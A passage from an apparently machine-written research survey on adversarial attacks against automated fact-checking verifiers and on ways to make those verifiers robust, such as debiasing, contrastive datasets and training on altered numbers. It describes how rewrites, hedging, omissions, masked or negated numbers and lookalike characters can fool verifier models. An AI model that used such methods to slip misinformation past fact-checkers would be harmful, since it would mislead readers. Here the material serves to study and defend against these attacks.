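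In a repair test, a language model edited rewrites that had fooled the verifier but changed the claim's meaning. It restored the missing or altered content and kept the rest of the wording where possible. Of 40 corrected rewrites, 9 still fooled the verifier. The other 31 had apparently succeeded because they changed the meaning, although the edits also altered some wording. With only 40 cases, the share that would still fool the verifier after repair could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%.

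The definition of validity matters more than these errors. An earlier version of AtomEval rejected a rewrite outright only if it matched three parts of an atom and changed the fourth. Leaving out a fact lowered a rewrite's score but didn't disqualify it. Under that rule, attacks in which the language model Qwen2.5 omitted facts had an ordinary success rate of 55.50% and a validity-aware rate of 52.00% against a verifier based on Llama-3-8B. An attack that omits facts will look far stronger under a measure that tolerates missing content, although these results aren't directly comparable with those of the later experiment, which used different models.

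AtomEval also depends on splitting claims correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split. This is less of a concern for short FEVER claims than for long claims with conditions or comparisons.

### Whether a vaguer claim should count

One objection to AtomEval is that an attacker doesn't need to preserve a falsehood exactly, since a vaguer claim may get past a verifier and still leave readers with a false belief. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than it states, and that professional fact-checkers are expected to catch such claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) distinguishes two ways of misleading readers like this. Paltering uses true statements but omits important context, and weasel words such as "some" or "experts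 believe" make a statement vague.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) found that successful rewrites of political claims used hedging words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. People also find it harder to judge whether such rewrites preserve meaning than whether they are coherent. Three annotators agreed perfectly on coherence, but their agreement on meaning had a kappa of 0.610.

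AtomEval excludes some genuine verifier errors. In one rewrite, GPT-4.1 changed the claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk to say that it is a piece of furniture. AtomEval marks this as scope loss, but the new claim is still false. It didn't fool the verifier, but if it had, the verifier would have been wrong. VASR measures whether an attack preserves a particular claim, which is stricter than preserving its correct label.

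The published counts don't show how many rewrites fall into this middle group. Of the 293 invalid omissions by Mistral that fooled Gemma, 133 had drifted towards the evidence. If those were all true and the other 160 were all still false, Gemma would have made a real mistake on about 43% of claims, not 0.27%. That is probably far too high, since many omissions are, like the remark about explosives, too vague to refute. But 0.27% may understate Gemma's errors, even if it is about right for how often the original falsehood got through.

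The objection doesn't justify using the ordinary success rate either. Telling readers that *Danger UXB* is a television series doesn't mislead them, and a remark that never names the series can't spread a falsehood about it. To show that vague rewrites work as misinformation, researchers would have to ask people what they believe after reading the rewrites.

A verifier may also need different abilities to detect misleading omissions. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often tell how readers were likely to interpret a message, but were less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when it did so by leaving out information.

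*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a less strict test, under which missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. The test is meant for claims that a system extracts from longer texts, but it separates two cases that AtomEval treats alike. Changing "piece of furniture" back to "desk" leaves the claim false, so the lost detail is harmless. The claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film is true, but restoring the year 2010 makes it false, so a verifier that accepts the shorter version hasn't accepted the original falsehood.

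## Debiasing and retraining of fine-tuned verifiers

Verifiers trained on FEVER did badly on the symmetric test set, so researchers looked for other ways to train them. Debiasing changes the training data or objective so that a model gains less from shortcuts. Other researchers collected new data in which the claim's wording reveals little about the label. Most of these methods address clues in the claim's wording, and it is less clear how much they help against other attacks.

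### Giving more weight to the exceptions

A phrase such as "did not" works as a shortcut because few training claims contradict it. The remedy that Schuster and colleagues tried is to make those few claims count for more. Before training the verifier, they calculate an extra weight $\alpha^{(i)} \geq 0$ for each training example $i$. For a phrase $w_j$ and a label $c$, the weighted share of the phrase's claims that have that label is

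$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in \text{claim } i,\ y_i = c}\left(1+\alpha^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in \text{claim } i}\left(1+\alpha^{(i)}\right)}$$

and the weights are the solution to

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big(\sum_j \max_c b_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\Big)$$

The first term is small when no phrase strongly favours one label, and the second penalises extreme weights. The verifier then trains on its usual loss, with each example's loss multiplied by $1+\alpha^{(i)}$.

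Suppose a phrase occurs in 80 refuted claims, 10 supported ones and 10 undecidable ones. If each refuted claim has a weight of 1 and each of the other 20 has a weight of 8, every label has a total weight of 80 and the phrase no longer predicts the label. In the real training data, reweighting reduced the share of "did not" that falls in refuted claims from 83% to 35%.

BERT's accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the symmetric pairs and fell by 1.6 on ordinary claims. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the pairs and lost 4.8 on ordinary claims. Some loss is expected, because the shortcuts also work on ordinary development claims. BERT's gain is small considering how thoroughly the weights reduced the link between giveaway phrases and labels. Either BERT was also using cues that a list of phrases doesn't capture, or many of its errors on the symmetric pairs had other causes.

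### Training alongside a claim-only model

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) replaced the list of phrases with a claim-only model, which can learn any cue in the claim's wording. They trained it alongside the verifier and discarded it afterwards. The claim-only model's loss didn't update the parts it shared with the verifier, so training it couldn't pass its shortcuts to the verifier.

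Their first method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If $p_M(k)$ is the verifier's probability for label $k$ and $p_B(k)$ is the claim-only model's, the combined probability is

$$p_C(k) = \frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)}$$

Training minimises $-\log p_C(y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The verifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct label's score has size $1-p_M(y)$. With this loss, it has size $1-p_C(y)$, so the verifier learns little from an example that the combined model already confidently labels correctly.

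For example, suppose a claim contains "did not". The verifier gives probabilities of 0.3 for supported, 0.5 for refuted and 0.2 for not enough info, and the claim-only model gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The products are 0.015, 0.45 and 0.01, which sum to 0.475. If the correct label is refuted, $p_C(y) = 0.45/0.475 \approx 0.947$, so the gradient is 0.053 instead of 0.5, about a tenth of its usual size. If the correct label is supported, the shortcut is wrong and $p_C(y)$ is only 0.032, so the gradient is 0.968, larger than the usual 0.7.

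The second method, debiased focal loss, leaves the verifier's probabilities alone and scales each example's loss by how badly the claim-only model does on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-p_B(y_i)\right)^{\gamma}\log p_M(y_i)$$

The original paper's formula lacks the minus sign that *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) includes. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. The next table applies both methods to the same example and adds a third case, in which the claim-only model has no preference.

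| Case | Claim-only probability of correct label | Ordinary gradient | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted, shortcut right | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Supported, shortcut wrong | 0.05 | 0.700 | 0.968 | 0.632 |
| Refuted, no shortcut | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.222 |

Focal loss gives almost no weight to claims on which the shortcut works, and it also more than halves the gradient for claims with no shortcut. That may be why it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by 2.9 points, while product of experts raised it by 0.5 points.

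Both methods assume that an example is of little use if the claim-only model gets it right. But a verifier may still need such examples to learn how claims relate to evidence.

### Generating pairs that contradict the shortcut

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, automated something close to the construction of the symmetric test set and used the results for training. Their method starts from a supported claim and its evidence, and works in two stages:

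1. A text generator, BART, rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it. The claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days becomes a claim that filming took less than 10 days.
2. A program finds the words that changed, looks for the original words in the evidence and replaces them there too. The altered evidence now supports the new claim and refutes the old one.

Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives one original example and three new ones. The program skips the second stage if more than three words changed, because larger replacements often produce illogical evidence. The whole process enlarged the training set by 58%.

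BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose by 10.1 points, averaged over five training runs. The new claims alone raised it by 2.2 points, and the altered evidence alone raised it by 8.3. The altered evidence probably helped more because it gives the same claim opposite labels, as the symmetric set does. The method also needs little data. With about 2,400 of the original training examples, it beat an ordinary BERT trained on the full original set, while product of experts hardly helped with so few examples.

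### Subtracting the claim-only answer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, left training almost unchanged. Their method, CLEVER, trains a verifier and a claim-only model separately, each with the usual loss, and subtracts one output from the other when judging a new claim:

$$O_u = O_{c,e} - O_c$$

Here $O_{c,e}$ holds the verifier's probabilities given the claim and evidence, and $O_c$ holds the claim-only model's. The label with the highest result wins.

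In one published case, a claim and its evidence list the US states that allow electrocution, but one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The verifier wrongly gives "supported" a probability of 0.89, and the claim-only model gives it 0.98. CLEVER subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's, which leaves −0.09 for "supported" and +0.09 for "refuted", so it correctly predicts "refuted".

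With two labels, this rule always picks the label that the evidence made more likely, however small the change. This works well for cancelling a shortcut, but it can also overturn a correct answer. If the claim-only model gave "refuted" 0.98 and the verifier gave it 0.95, CLEVER would answer "supported" even though both models scored "refuted" higher. Xu and colleagues mention a coefficient that could weaken the subtraction, but their formula omits it and their published cases are consistent with a coefficient of 1. They acknowledge that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious shortcut.

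The symmetric set can't reveal much of this drawback, because the wording of its claims doesn't help predict the label. Xu and colleagues also tested CLEVER on FEVER claims that a claim-only model gets wrong, where accuracy rose from 78.05% to 90.17%. If that was the same claim-only model whose output CLEVER subtracts, the subtraction would never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because the claim-only model always favours the wrong label on these claims. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims would be the most informative figure, but Xu and colleagues don't report it.

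### Comparing the gains

These are the accuracies that each method's own paper reports.

| Method | Model | Ordinary FEVER, before → after (%) | New symmetric pairs, before → after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | ESIM | 80.8 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 3.4 |
| Reweighting | BERT | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 | 3.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | 85.99 → 83.07 | 56.49 → 64.02 | 7.5 |
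| Product of experts | BERT | 85.99 → 86.46 | 56.49 → 66.25 | 9.8 |
| CrossAug | BERT | 86.15 → 85.34 | 58.77 → 68.90 | 10.1 |
| CLEVER | BERT, two labels | Not reported | 72.08 → 84.73 | 12.7 |

Baselines differ between papers, so small differences in gain mean little. For example, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a 5.1-point gain for reweighting because they compare its published score with their own lower baseline.

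CLEVER's baseline is much higher, at 72% compared with 56% to 59% for the others, because Xu and colleagues trained every model without undecidable claims. The other BERT models could answer "not enough info", which is never correct on this test. Removing that option probably explains most of the difference, which is larger than the gain from any method in the table. Some of the apparent reliance on shortcuts may therefore have been a tendency to answer "not enough info" to odd evidence. CLEVER still did best when Xu and colleagues retested the older methods without the "not enough info" label, with CrossAug gaining 6.8 points and product of experts 4.4.

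Later work on the three-label task improved little on CrossAug. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), which trains a separate biased model for each label, reports 68.1% on the symmetric set and 85.6% on ordinary FEVER.

A more direct remedy is to fine-tune a verifier on a small set of symmetric pairs. Thorne and Vlachos found that this raised BERT's accuracy on such pairs by about 10 points but lowered it on ordinary claims from 87% to 79%. When they used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task, accuracy on ordinary claims still fell to 82%. *ProoFVer* (2021) reports losses of more than 9% for two other verifiers and attributes them mainly to the symmetric pairs' lack of the third label, "not enough info".

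### VitaminC and evidence that changes

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* introduces VitaminC, a paired dataset that supplies contrasting examples on a much larger scale. Its creators collected about 200 million Wikipedia revisions and used a classifier to pick out edits that probably changed a fact. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found a factual change in 107,056 of them. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each change, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new one. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so one claim puts sales below 5 million and the other puts them above.

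The real revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Annotators made another 163,180 by altering FEVER evidence, in the same way as for the symmetric set. On the pairs from real revisions, a claim-only model scored 50%, no better than always answering "supported".

The next table covers two sizes of ALBERT. "Contest claims" are the supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0, and "trigger claims" are 186 of the claims that Atanasova and colleagues generated. The last column shows how often a model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the evidence changed to require a different verdict.

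| Model | Training data | FEVER (%) | Symmetric (%) | Contest claims (%) | Trigger claims (%) | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | FEVER | 95.07 | 81.18 | 62.01 | 3.33 | 55.53 |
| Base | VitaminC | 74.56 | 90.17 | 71.41 | 86.67 | 84.11 |
| Base | Both | 94.24 | 91.57 | 68.80 | 72.04 | 85.89 |
| Extra-large | FEVER | 96.47 | 87.08 | 72.58 | 32.80 | 64.59 |
| Extra-large | VitaminC | 75.99 | 94.80 | 82.51 | 67.20 | 89.57 |
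| Extra-large | Both | 96.05 | 94.80 | 80.94 | 65.59 | 90.94 |

Adding VitaminC to FEVER lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by less than a point for either model. The gains on symmetric claims are the least surprising, since the procedure that produced those claims also produced a third of VitaminC. The contest claims are a better test of transfer, and accuracy on them rose by 7 to 8 points. It also rose steadily when the researchers held the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs.

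The jump on trigger claims is harder to attribute to contrasting evidence. The base model scored 68.82% after training only on MNLI, which has no pairs with contrasting evidence, so much of the weakness seems to come from training on FEVER alone. The set of trigger claims is also small, and results on it vary a lot.

### Claims written to fool other players

FEVER's annotators had little reason to write difficult claims. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) made the task a game to give people that incentive. A player gets a Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim and marks the evidence for it. The game shows which passages a word-matching search would find for the claim and highlights the shared words, which encourages the player to use different ones.

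Other players then see two claims and try to spot the false one. They start with up to 120 points, which shrink as time passes and as they ask for evidence. If the players answer correctly, the writer gets the points they gave up; otherwise nobody scores. A writer therefore does best with a claim that people can judge correctly only after reading evidence. Players chose wrongly 20.4% of the time.

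The game produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. A claim-only model scored 61.9% on them, compared with 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. With gold evidence, BERT scored 78.1% on the game's claims and 93.3% on FEVER's. Evidence for the game's claims was also harder to find, with dense retrieval returning 42.6% of it in the first five passages, compared with 50.4% for FEVER.

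Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had misjudged. About half depended on reasoning or on the order and timing of events, and another 22% on paraphrase. In 16%, the claim pointed towards a related passage that didn't settle it, such as one about a baseball player's business investments when the evidence concerned his later job at a bank. Two of the 50 were mislabelled.

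These experiments measure how hard the claims are for models trained on the game's own data, but they don't show whether that training would protect a verifier against other attacks. Lee and colleagues instead used the dataset to test models trained on FEVER.

### Gains on other attacks

A remedy that teaches a verifier to compare claims with evidence should help against any valid attack. Lee and colleagues tested several methods in the same set-up, including simple paraphrasing of the training claims. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

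| Method | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial FEVER claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +3.10 | +0.26 | +2.99 |
| Product of experts | +6.53 | +1.41 | +5.88 |
| CrossAug | +10.13 | +2.12 | +3.36 |
| Paraphrased training claims | +0.25 | +2.87 | −0.21 |

Each debiasing method helped least on the adversarial claims. Paraphrasing helped most on those claims and almost not at all elsewhere, although differences of about a point are within the variation between training runs. These results are consistent with each method helping mainly on claims that resemble its training examples. CrossAug's training examples resemble the symmetric test, while paraphrased claims are more like rewording attacks.

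Scores on Fool Me Twice also remained low. BERT trained with product of experts reached 46.7%, less than a model would get by calling every claim true. This figure probably understates how well BERT compared claims with evidence, because the model could still answer "not enough info", which was always wrong in this test.

In their two-label set-up, Xu and colleagues found larger gains on adversarial claims, 6.4 points for CLEVER and 5.3 for product of experts. But CrossAug lost 0.2 points, so even how the methods rank depends on the set-up.

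Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give clearer evidence that debiasing helps only against the shortcut it targets. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which rules based on shared words and sentence structure fail. Debiasing against cues in the hypothesis, which corresponds to the claim in claim verification, lowered the model's HANS accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Debiasing against the shared-word rules raised it by 4.4 to 7.4 points. Training against both shortcuts kept most of both benefits, but the researchers had to know the shortcuts in advance.

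Training BERT on SNLI with product of experts improved its results on ten other inference datasets by 0.2 to 3.8 points. However, the researchers tuned the strength of debiasing on development data from each dataset, which a defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found defences for only 10 of the 38 claim attacks they covered, and for 13 of 53 when they included attacks on evidence and on claim-evidence pairs. The count of 10 is generous because three of those attacks are included on the basis of CLEVER, which wasn't designed for them. Liu and colleagues also report that CLEVER gains about 10 points on adversarial claims, but the gain is the 6.4 points given above, a relative improvement of 10.35%.

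The other seven attacks count as covered because of the repair by Hidey's team in FEVER 2.0. That repair didn't improve label accuracy on three of them: multi-hop claims, claims combining several facts and times, and claims with replaced words. But the survey's list of defences omits VitaminC, which improved accuracy on the contest's claims as a whole. The count is therefore a better measure of which attacks researchers have tried to defend against than of which ones verifiers now withstand.

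Training on general data can work almost as well as training on the attacks themselves. *ProoFVer*, which builds a step-by-step logical proof for each verdict, scored 82.79% on the FEVER 2.0 contest's claims after fine-tuning on other claims from the contest's participants and on symmetric pairs. The larger ALBERT scored 82.51% after training on VitaminC alone, which included none of the contest's attacks.

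### Larger models without debiasing

Pretraining also improved while researchers were developing these remedies. With FEVER as the only training data, moving from the base to the extra-large ALBERT raised accuracy on contest claims by 10.6 points, compared with 6.8 points from adding VitaminC to the base model's training data. On the symmetric set, adding VitaminC helped more, raising accuracy by 10.4 points compared with 5.9 for the larger model.

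The larger model narrowed the gap between ordinary and contest claims from 33 points to 24, and adding VitaminC narrowed it further, to 15. Without VitaminC, the larger model also kept its old verdict on more than a third of the claims whose evidence had changed. Size and better data therefore seem to help in partly different ways, and neither was enough in these experiments.

The 2026 results for fine-tuned verifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters are similarly mixed. Gemma-7B withstood Cen and colleagues' meaning-preserving rewrites far better than BERT did, but Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than the much smaller RoBERTa on Leite and colleagues' persuasive FEVER rewrites.

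## Changed numbers as a test of adversarial training

Most of the remedies so far target shortcuts in the training data. A simpler approach is to train a model directly on the attack. Altered numbers are a good way to test this approach because a program can change a number and usually determine the new label. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) measured how well language models detect such changes, and *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) trained models to detect them.

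*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 real claims involving numbers or dates, which 45 fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or conflicting. Aarnes and Setty used only the true and false ones. The models received the fact-checkers' own account of each case as evidence, with the summary of the verdict removed.

### Six ways to change a number

The six changes build on tests that Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, devised for claims about tables. The next table shows all six applied to the true claim that the US unemployment rate fell to 3.5% in February 2020.

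| Change | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits become words) | three point five percent | six percent |
| Approximation | about 3.5% | about 5% |
| Range | between 3.15% and 3.85% | between 5% and 6% |
| Random replacement | None | 8.1% |
| Masking | None | #### |
| Negation | None | −3.5% |

A false claim keeps its label under every change. The researchers didn't try to turn false claims into true ones, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting one number may not make it true.

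"Six percent" is a more obvious error than most of the test's spelled-out numbers. The rule in *NumPert* is to raise a number by only 10% before spelling it out, which would turn 3.5% into 3.85%. False approximations differ from the original number by 40% or 50%.

Some of the labels are debatable. A reader would probably say that a claim containing "####" can't be checked, and under FEVER's labels it would be "not enough info". Aarnes and Setty use only two labels, so they count it as false. In another published example, "over 30 million" is changed to "over 10–15 million" and the result is labeled false, although anything over 30 million is also over 15 million.

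### What untrained models miss

The 2025 study tested GPT-5, among other models, with instructions but no examples. GPT-5 rejected 86% to 94% of the true claims that numeration, approximation, range or random replacement had made false, but only 33.33% of negated claims and 19.72% of masked ones. The paper's headline finding, a drop of up to 62 percentage points in the accuracy of leading commercial models, also comes from masked claims.

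Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning that two models wrote before answering. The models often treated a masked number as a blank to fill in from the evidence, and dismissed a minus sign as a typo. One claim gave a figure of 34,000 veterans, but the evidence supported at most 23,000. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning about it and repeated the figure from the evidence 198 times without reaching the right answer.

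Including one short example of each change in the prompt helped, but it also made models less likely to accept correct numbers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 16% to 68% on masked claims but fell from 62% to 44% on true claims in which a correct range replaced the number.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse

In the 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty used QLoRA to train Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family. QLoRA compresses the model's weights and keeps them fixed, then trains small matrices $A$ and $B$ to adjust them. The trained model uses $W + BA$ where the original uses a weight matrix $W$. $A$ and $B$ have a rank of 32, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W$.

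One version was trained only on unaltered claims, and another on equal numbers of unaltered and altered claims, including all six kinds of change. The first row of the table gives their accuracy on unaltered true claims, and the other rows give their accuracy on true claims that a change had made false.

| Change (number of claims) | Untrained (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Trained on all six (%) |
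|---|---|---|---|
| None (264) | 86.35 | 95.83 | 93.18 |
| Approximation (139) | 85.05 | 8.63 | 95.68 |
| Numeration (216) | 69.59 | 7.41 | 96.30 |
| Range (190) | 82.35 | 9.47 | 95.79 |
| Random replacement (216) | 86.98 | 12.50 | 99.54 |
| Masking (216) | 8.87 | 5.56 | 100.00 |
| Negation (52) | 27.27 | 7.69 | 98.08 |
| Average for altered claims | 62.80 | 8.65 | 97.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called 96% of the original claims true and still called about 91% of the altered ones true, so changing the number hardly affected its answers. It also labelled 96.75% of unaltered false claims correctly, so it wasn't calling everything true. It must have used something other than the number to tell true claims from false ones.

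Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking the claim. The evidence may also have revealed the labels, because fact-checkers write to justify a verdict and their tone could indicate it even without the summary. If each text in the training data is paired with only one claim and one label, a model gains little from comparing the numbers.

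Training on altered claims makes that shortcut much less useful, because the same evidence appears with both a true claim and a false version of it. CrossAug and VitaminC also use near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Testing a model that sees only the evidence would show how well the evidence alone predicts the label, but Aarnes and Setty don't report such a test.

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 8.65% and 97.67%. The untrained model's 62.80% is less certain because the researchers discarded about 18% of its answers on these claims for not being in the required format. Counting those answers as errors would lower its average to about 52%. With uncompressed weights, the untrained model averaged 48.74%, but the researchers discarded more than half of its answers.

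### Training on only some of the changes

Other versions of Qwen3-8B were trained on only one kind of change. The next table compares some of them on claims that a change turned from true to false and on claims that stayed true after a numeration, approximation or range change.

| Altered claims in training | Claims made false (%) | Claims still true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.65 | 95.78 |
| Masking only | 42.47 | 93.21 |
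| Range only | 55.10 | 94.86 |
| Numeration only | 76.00 | 67.89 |
| Random replacement only | 80.56 | 58.90 |
| All six | 97.67 | 91.38 |

Random replacement was the best single type for detecting false claims, but training on it made the model reject many true ones. When a correct range replaced the number in a true claim, the model accepted the claim only 18.42% of the time. It had apparently learned to reject any number that didn't match the evidence exactly.

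Joshi and He (2021) studied the same problem in natural language inference in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They found that a model trained on small edits that reverse the label can learn to rely on whatever people edited and neglect other useful parts of the sentence. For example, a model trained on edits that inserted words had 55.00% accuracy on edits involving negation, compared with 69.25% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. In a simplified linear model, they proved that edited examples do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

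Aarnes and Setty also left out one kind of change at a time from training. Accuracy on the omitted kind stayed above 93% for approximation, range and random replacement, but fell to 67.31% for negation, 62.04% for numeration and 13.43% for masking. So their conclusion that the gains extend to unseen kinds of change holds for only three of the six.

The result for masking is unsurprising, because training on the other changes wouldn't teach a model that a hidden number makes a claim false. Perfect accuracy after training on masked claims is also unimpressive. Every masked claim in the data is false, so the model can label it by spotting the "#" symbols, without reading the evidence.

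For numeration, the researchers suggest that a model has to learn which words correspond to which digits. But the model that never trained on numeration accepted 93.06% of true claims whose numbers had only been spelled out, so it could evidently already match words to digits. The small size of the false changes is a more likely cause. The model had learned to accept ranges reaching 10% either side of the correct number, so it may also have accepted numbers that were off by 10%.

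### Whether the trained model compares quantities

A trained model might recognise signs that a claim was edited instead of comparing it with the evidence. Aarnes and Setty argue against this, noting that training helped most when the number had changed least. Accuracy rose by 7.50 points for changes of up to 10%, but by only 2.91 points for changes of more than 100%.

However, the untrained model already scored 96.69% on the largest changes, so there was little room for improvement. Training still removed a larger share of errors on the largest changes (about 88%) than on the smallest (about 62%).

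The true claims are better evidence that the model compares quantities. Spelled-out numbers, approximations and ranges occur in both true and false claims, so the model can't infer the label from their presence alone. The model trained on all six changes correctly classified more than 95% of the false versions and 91.38% of the true ones.

The skill also carried over to Spanish. On Spanish claims that were true until a change made them false, the trained model scored 97.07% and the untrained one 73.71%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the untrained model gave a usable answer for only 175 of the 717 claims. On true claims that stayed true, both models scored about 79%.

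### When the evidence changes instead

A verifier should also change its verdict when the number in the evidence changes but the claim does not. Aarnes and Setty tested this on 11,887 examples from VitaminC, which pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. "Both versions right" is the share of pairs in which the model judged the claim correctly against both sentences.

| Training data | VitaminC accuracy (%) | Both versions right (%) | QuanTemp accuracy (%) |
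|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96 | 84.25 | Not reported |
| Altered QuanTemp claims | 78.35 | 54.45 | 97.52 |
| VitaminC | 98.05 | 96.56 | 80.86 |
| Both datasets | 98.25 | 97.15 | 98.20 |

Training on altered claims made the model worse at handling changed evidence. It accepted a claim that the evidence refuted in 31.5% of pairs, compared with 8.4% for the model without this training. For instance, it judged that a gross of $24.9 million supported a claim of more than $25 million. It seemed to check whether the two numbers were close rather than whether one was larger.

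The training data may have encouraged this. A model trained to call "over 10–15 million" false when the true figure is above 30 million learns to ignore the word "over". A prompt that explained how to check such limits raised the trained model's VitaminC accuracy from 78.35% to 85.16%, still below that of the untrained model.

Aarnes and Setty conclude that handling changed claims and handling changed evidence are separate skills, and that a model can learn both together. Their results clearly show that training on both helps, but it is less clear that the difference lies in which text changed. VitaminC also contains claims with upper or lower limits, and its evidence has a median length of 26 words, compared with 535 in QuanTemp. They say this difference in length means the measured loss is an underestimate. An overestimate seems more likely, because unfamiliar evidence would exaggerate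 any loss caused by the change of task.

The untrained model also had the advantage of writing several hundred tokens of reasoning per example, whereas after training, the models gave only a verdict. Of the untrained model's answers in the required format, 96.68% were correct. Most of its seven-point gap to the model trained on VitaminC therefore came from unusable answers, which this test counted as errors.

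### Small trained models and GPT-5.4 Pro

The 2026 study also reports that small trained models beat much larger commercial ones. The table shows accuracy on claims that were true until a change made them false. The commercial models received instructions but no examples, while the two Qwen3 models were trained on all six changes.

| Change | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, trained (%) | Qwen3-8B, trained (%) |
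|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 92.70 | 91.97 | 87.05 | 95.68 |
| Numeration | 86.06 | 86.05 | 76.85 | 96.30 |
| Range | 93.44 | 92.43 | 78.95 | 95.79 |
| Random replacement | 90.14 | 92.06 | 95.37 | 99.54 |
| Masking | 17.00 | 19.62 | 99.54 | 100.00 |
| Negation | 39.22 | 53.85 | 100.00 | 98.08 |
| Average | 73.96 | 73.91 | 88.44 | 97.67 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's average is low mainly because of masked claims, which are labelled "false" by a convention that the model was not given. Without them, its average would be about 87%, with each change weighted by its number of test claims. Leaving out the 52 negated claims as well would raise it to about 90%.

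On the remaining four changes, the trained Qwen3-8B still leads with about 97%, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averages about 84% and falls behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Its apparent lead over GPT-5.4 Pro therefore depends on masked and negated claims.

GPT-5.4 Pro's 90% may overstate its ability to notice changed numbers, because it also called about 22% of the unaltered true claims false. It may have judged some of those claims by a stricter standard than the fact-checkers used. The Qwen3 models had the advantage of training on more than 3,000 other claims from the same collection, so they could learn its labelling conventions as well as the six changes.

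The comparison is also becoming dated. Fortune (2026) reported the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The latest is GPT-6.2 Astra, which Keverenge (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

All the models received the gold evidence, so these scores don't measure how well a complete system would handle altered numbers. Scores on QuanTemp are much lower in more realistic conditions, even for unaltered claims. With retrieved evidence and the "conflicting" label included, the best model V and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 58.32. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* reached 58.98 on the dataset's English claims, also with three labels.

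## How large language model verifiers fare against these attacks

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 17 kinds of small edit to FEVER's test claims and left the evidence unchanged. Some edits imitate ordinary mistakes, such as typos and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Others replace letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, or with similar-looking digits and symbols (known as LEET).

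The researchers tested four models: BERT, which they trained on FEVER, and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they only prompted. Mistral and Gemma were tuned to follow instructions, while Llama 3 was the base version. A zero-shot prompt contained only instructions, and a few-shot prompt added six labelled examples. The researchers also tried a zero-shot prompt that asked Mistral and Gemma to think step by step.

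### Typos, meaningless endings and disguised letters

The first row of the table gives accuracy on unaltered claims, and the other rows give attack success rates, all as percentages. For lookalikes and LEET, the table uses the heavier of two settings.

| Edit | BERT | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot | Mistral, step by step | Gemma, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
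| None (accuracy) | 94 | 57 | 67 | 73 | 84 | 81 | 77 |
| Contractions | 13 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Synonyms | 13 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
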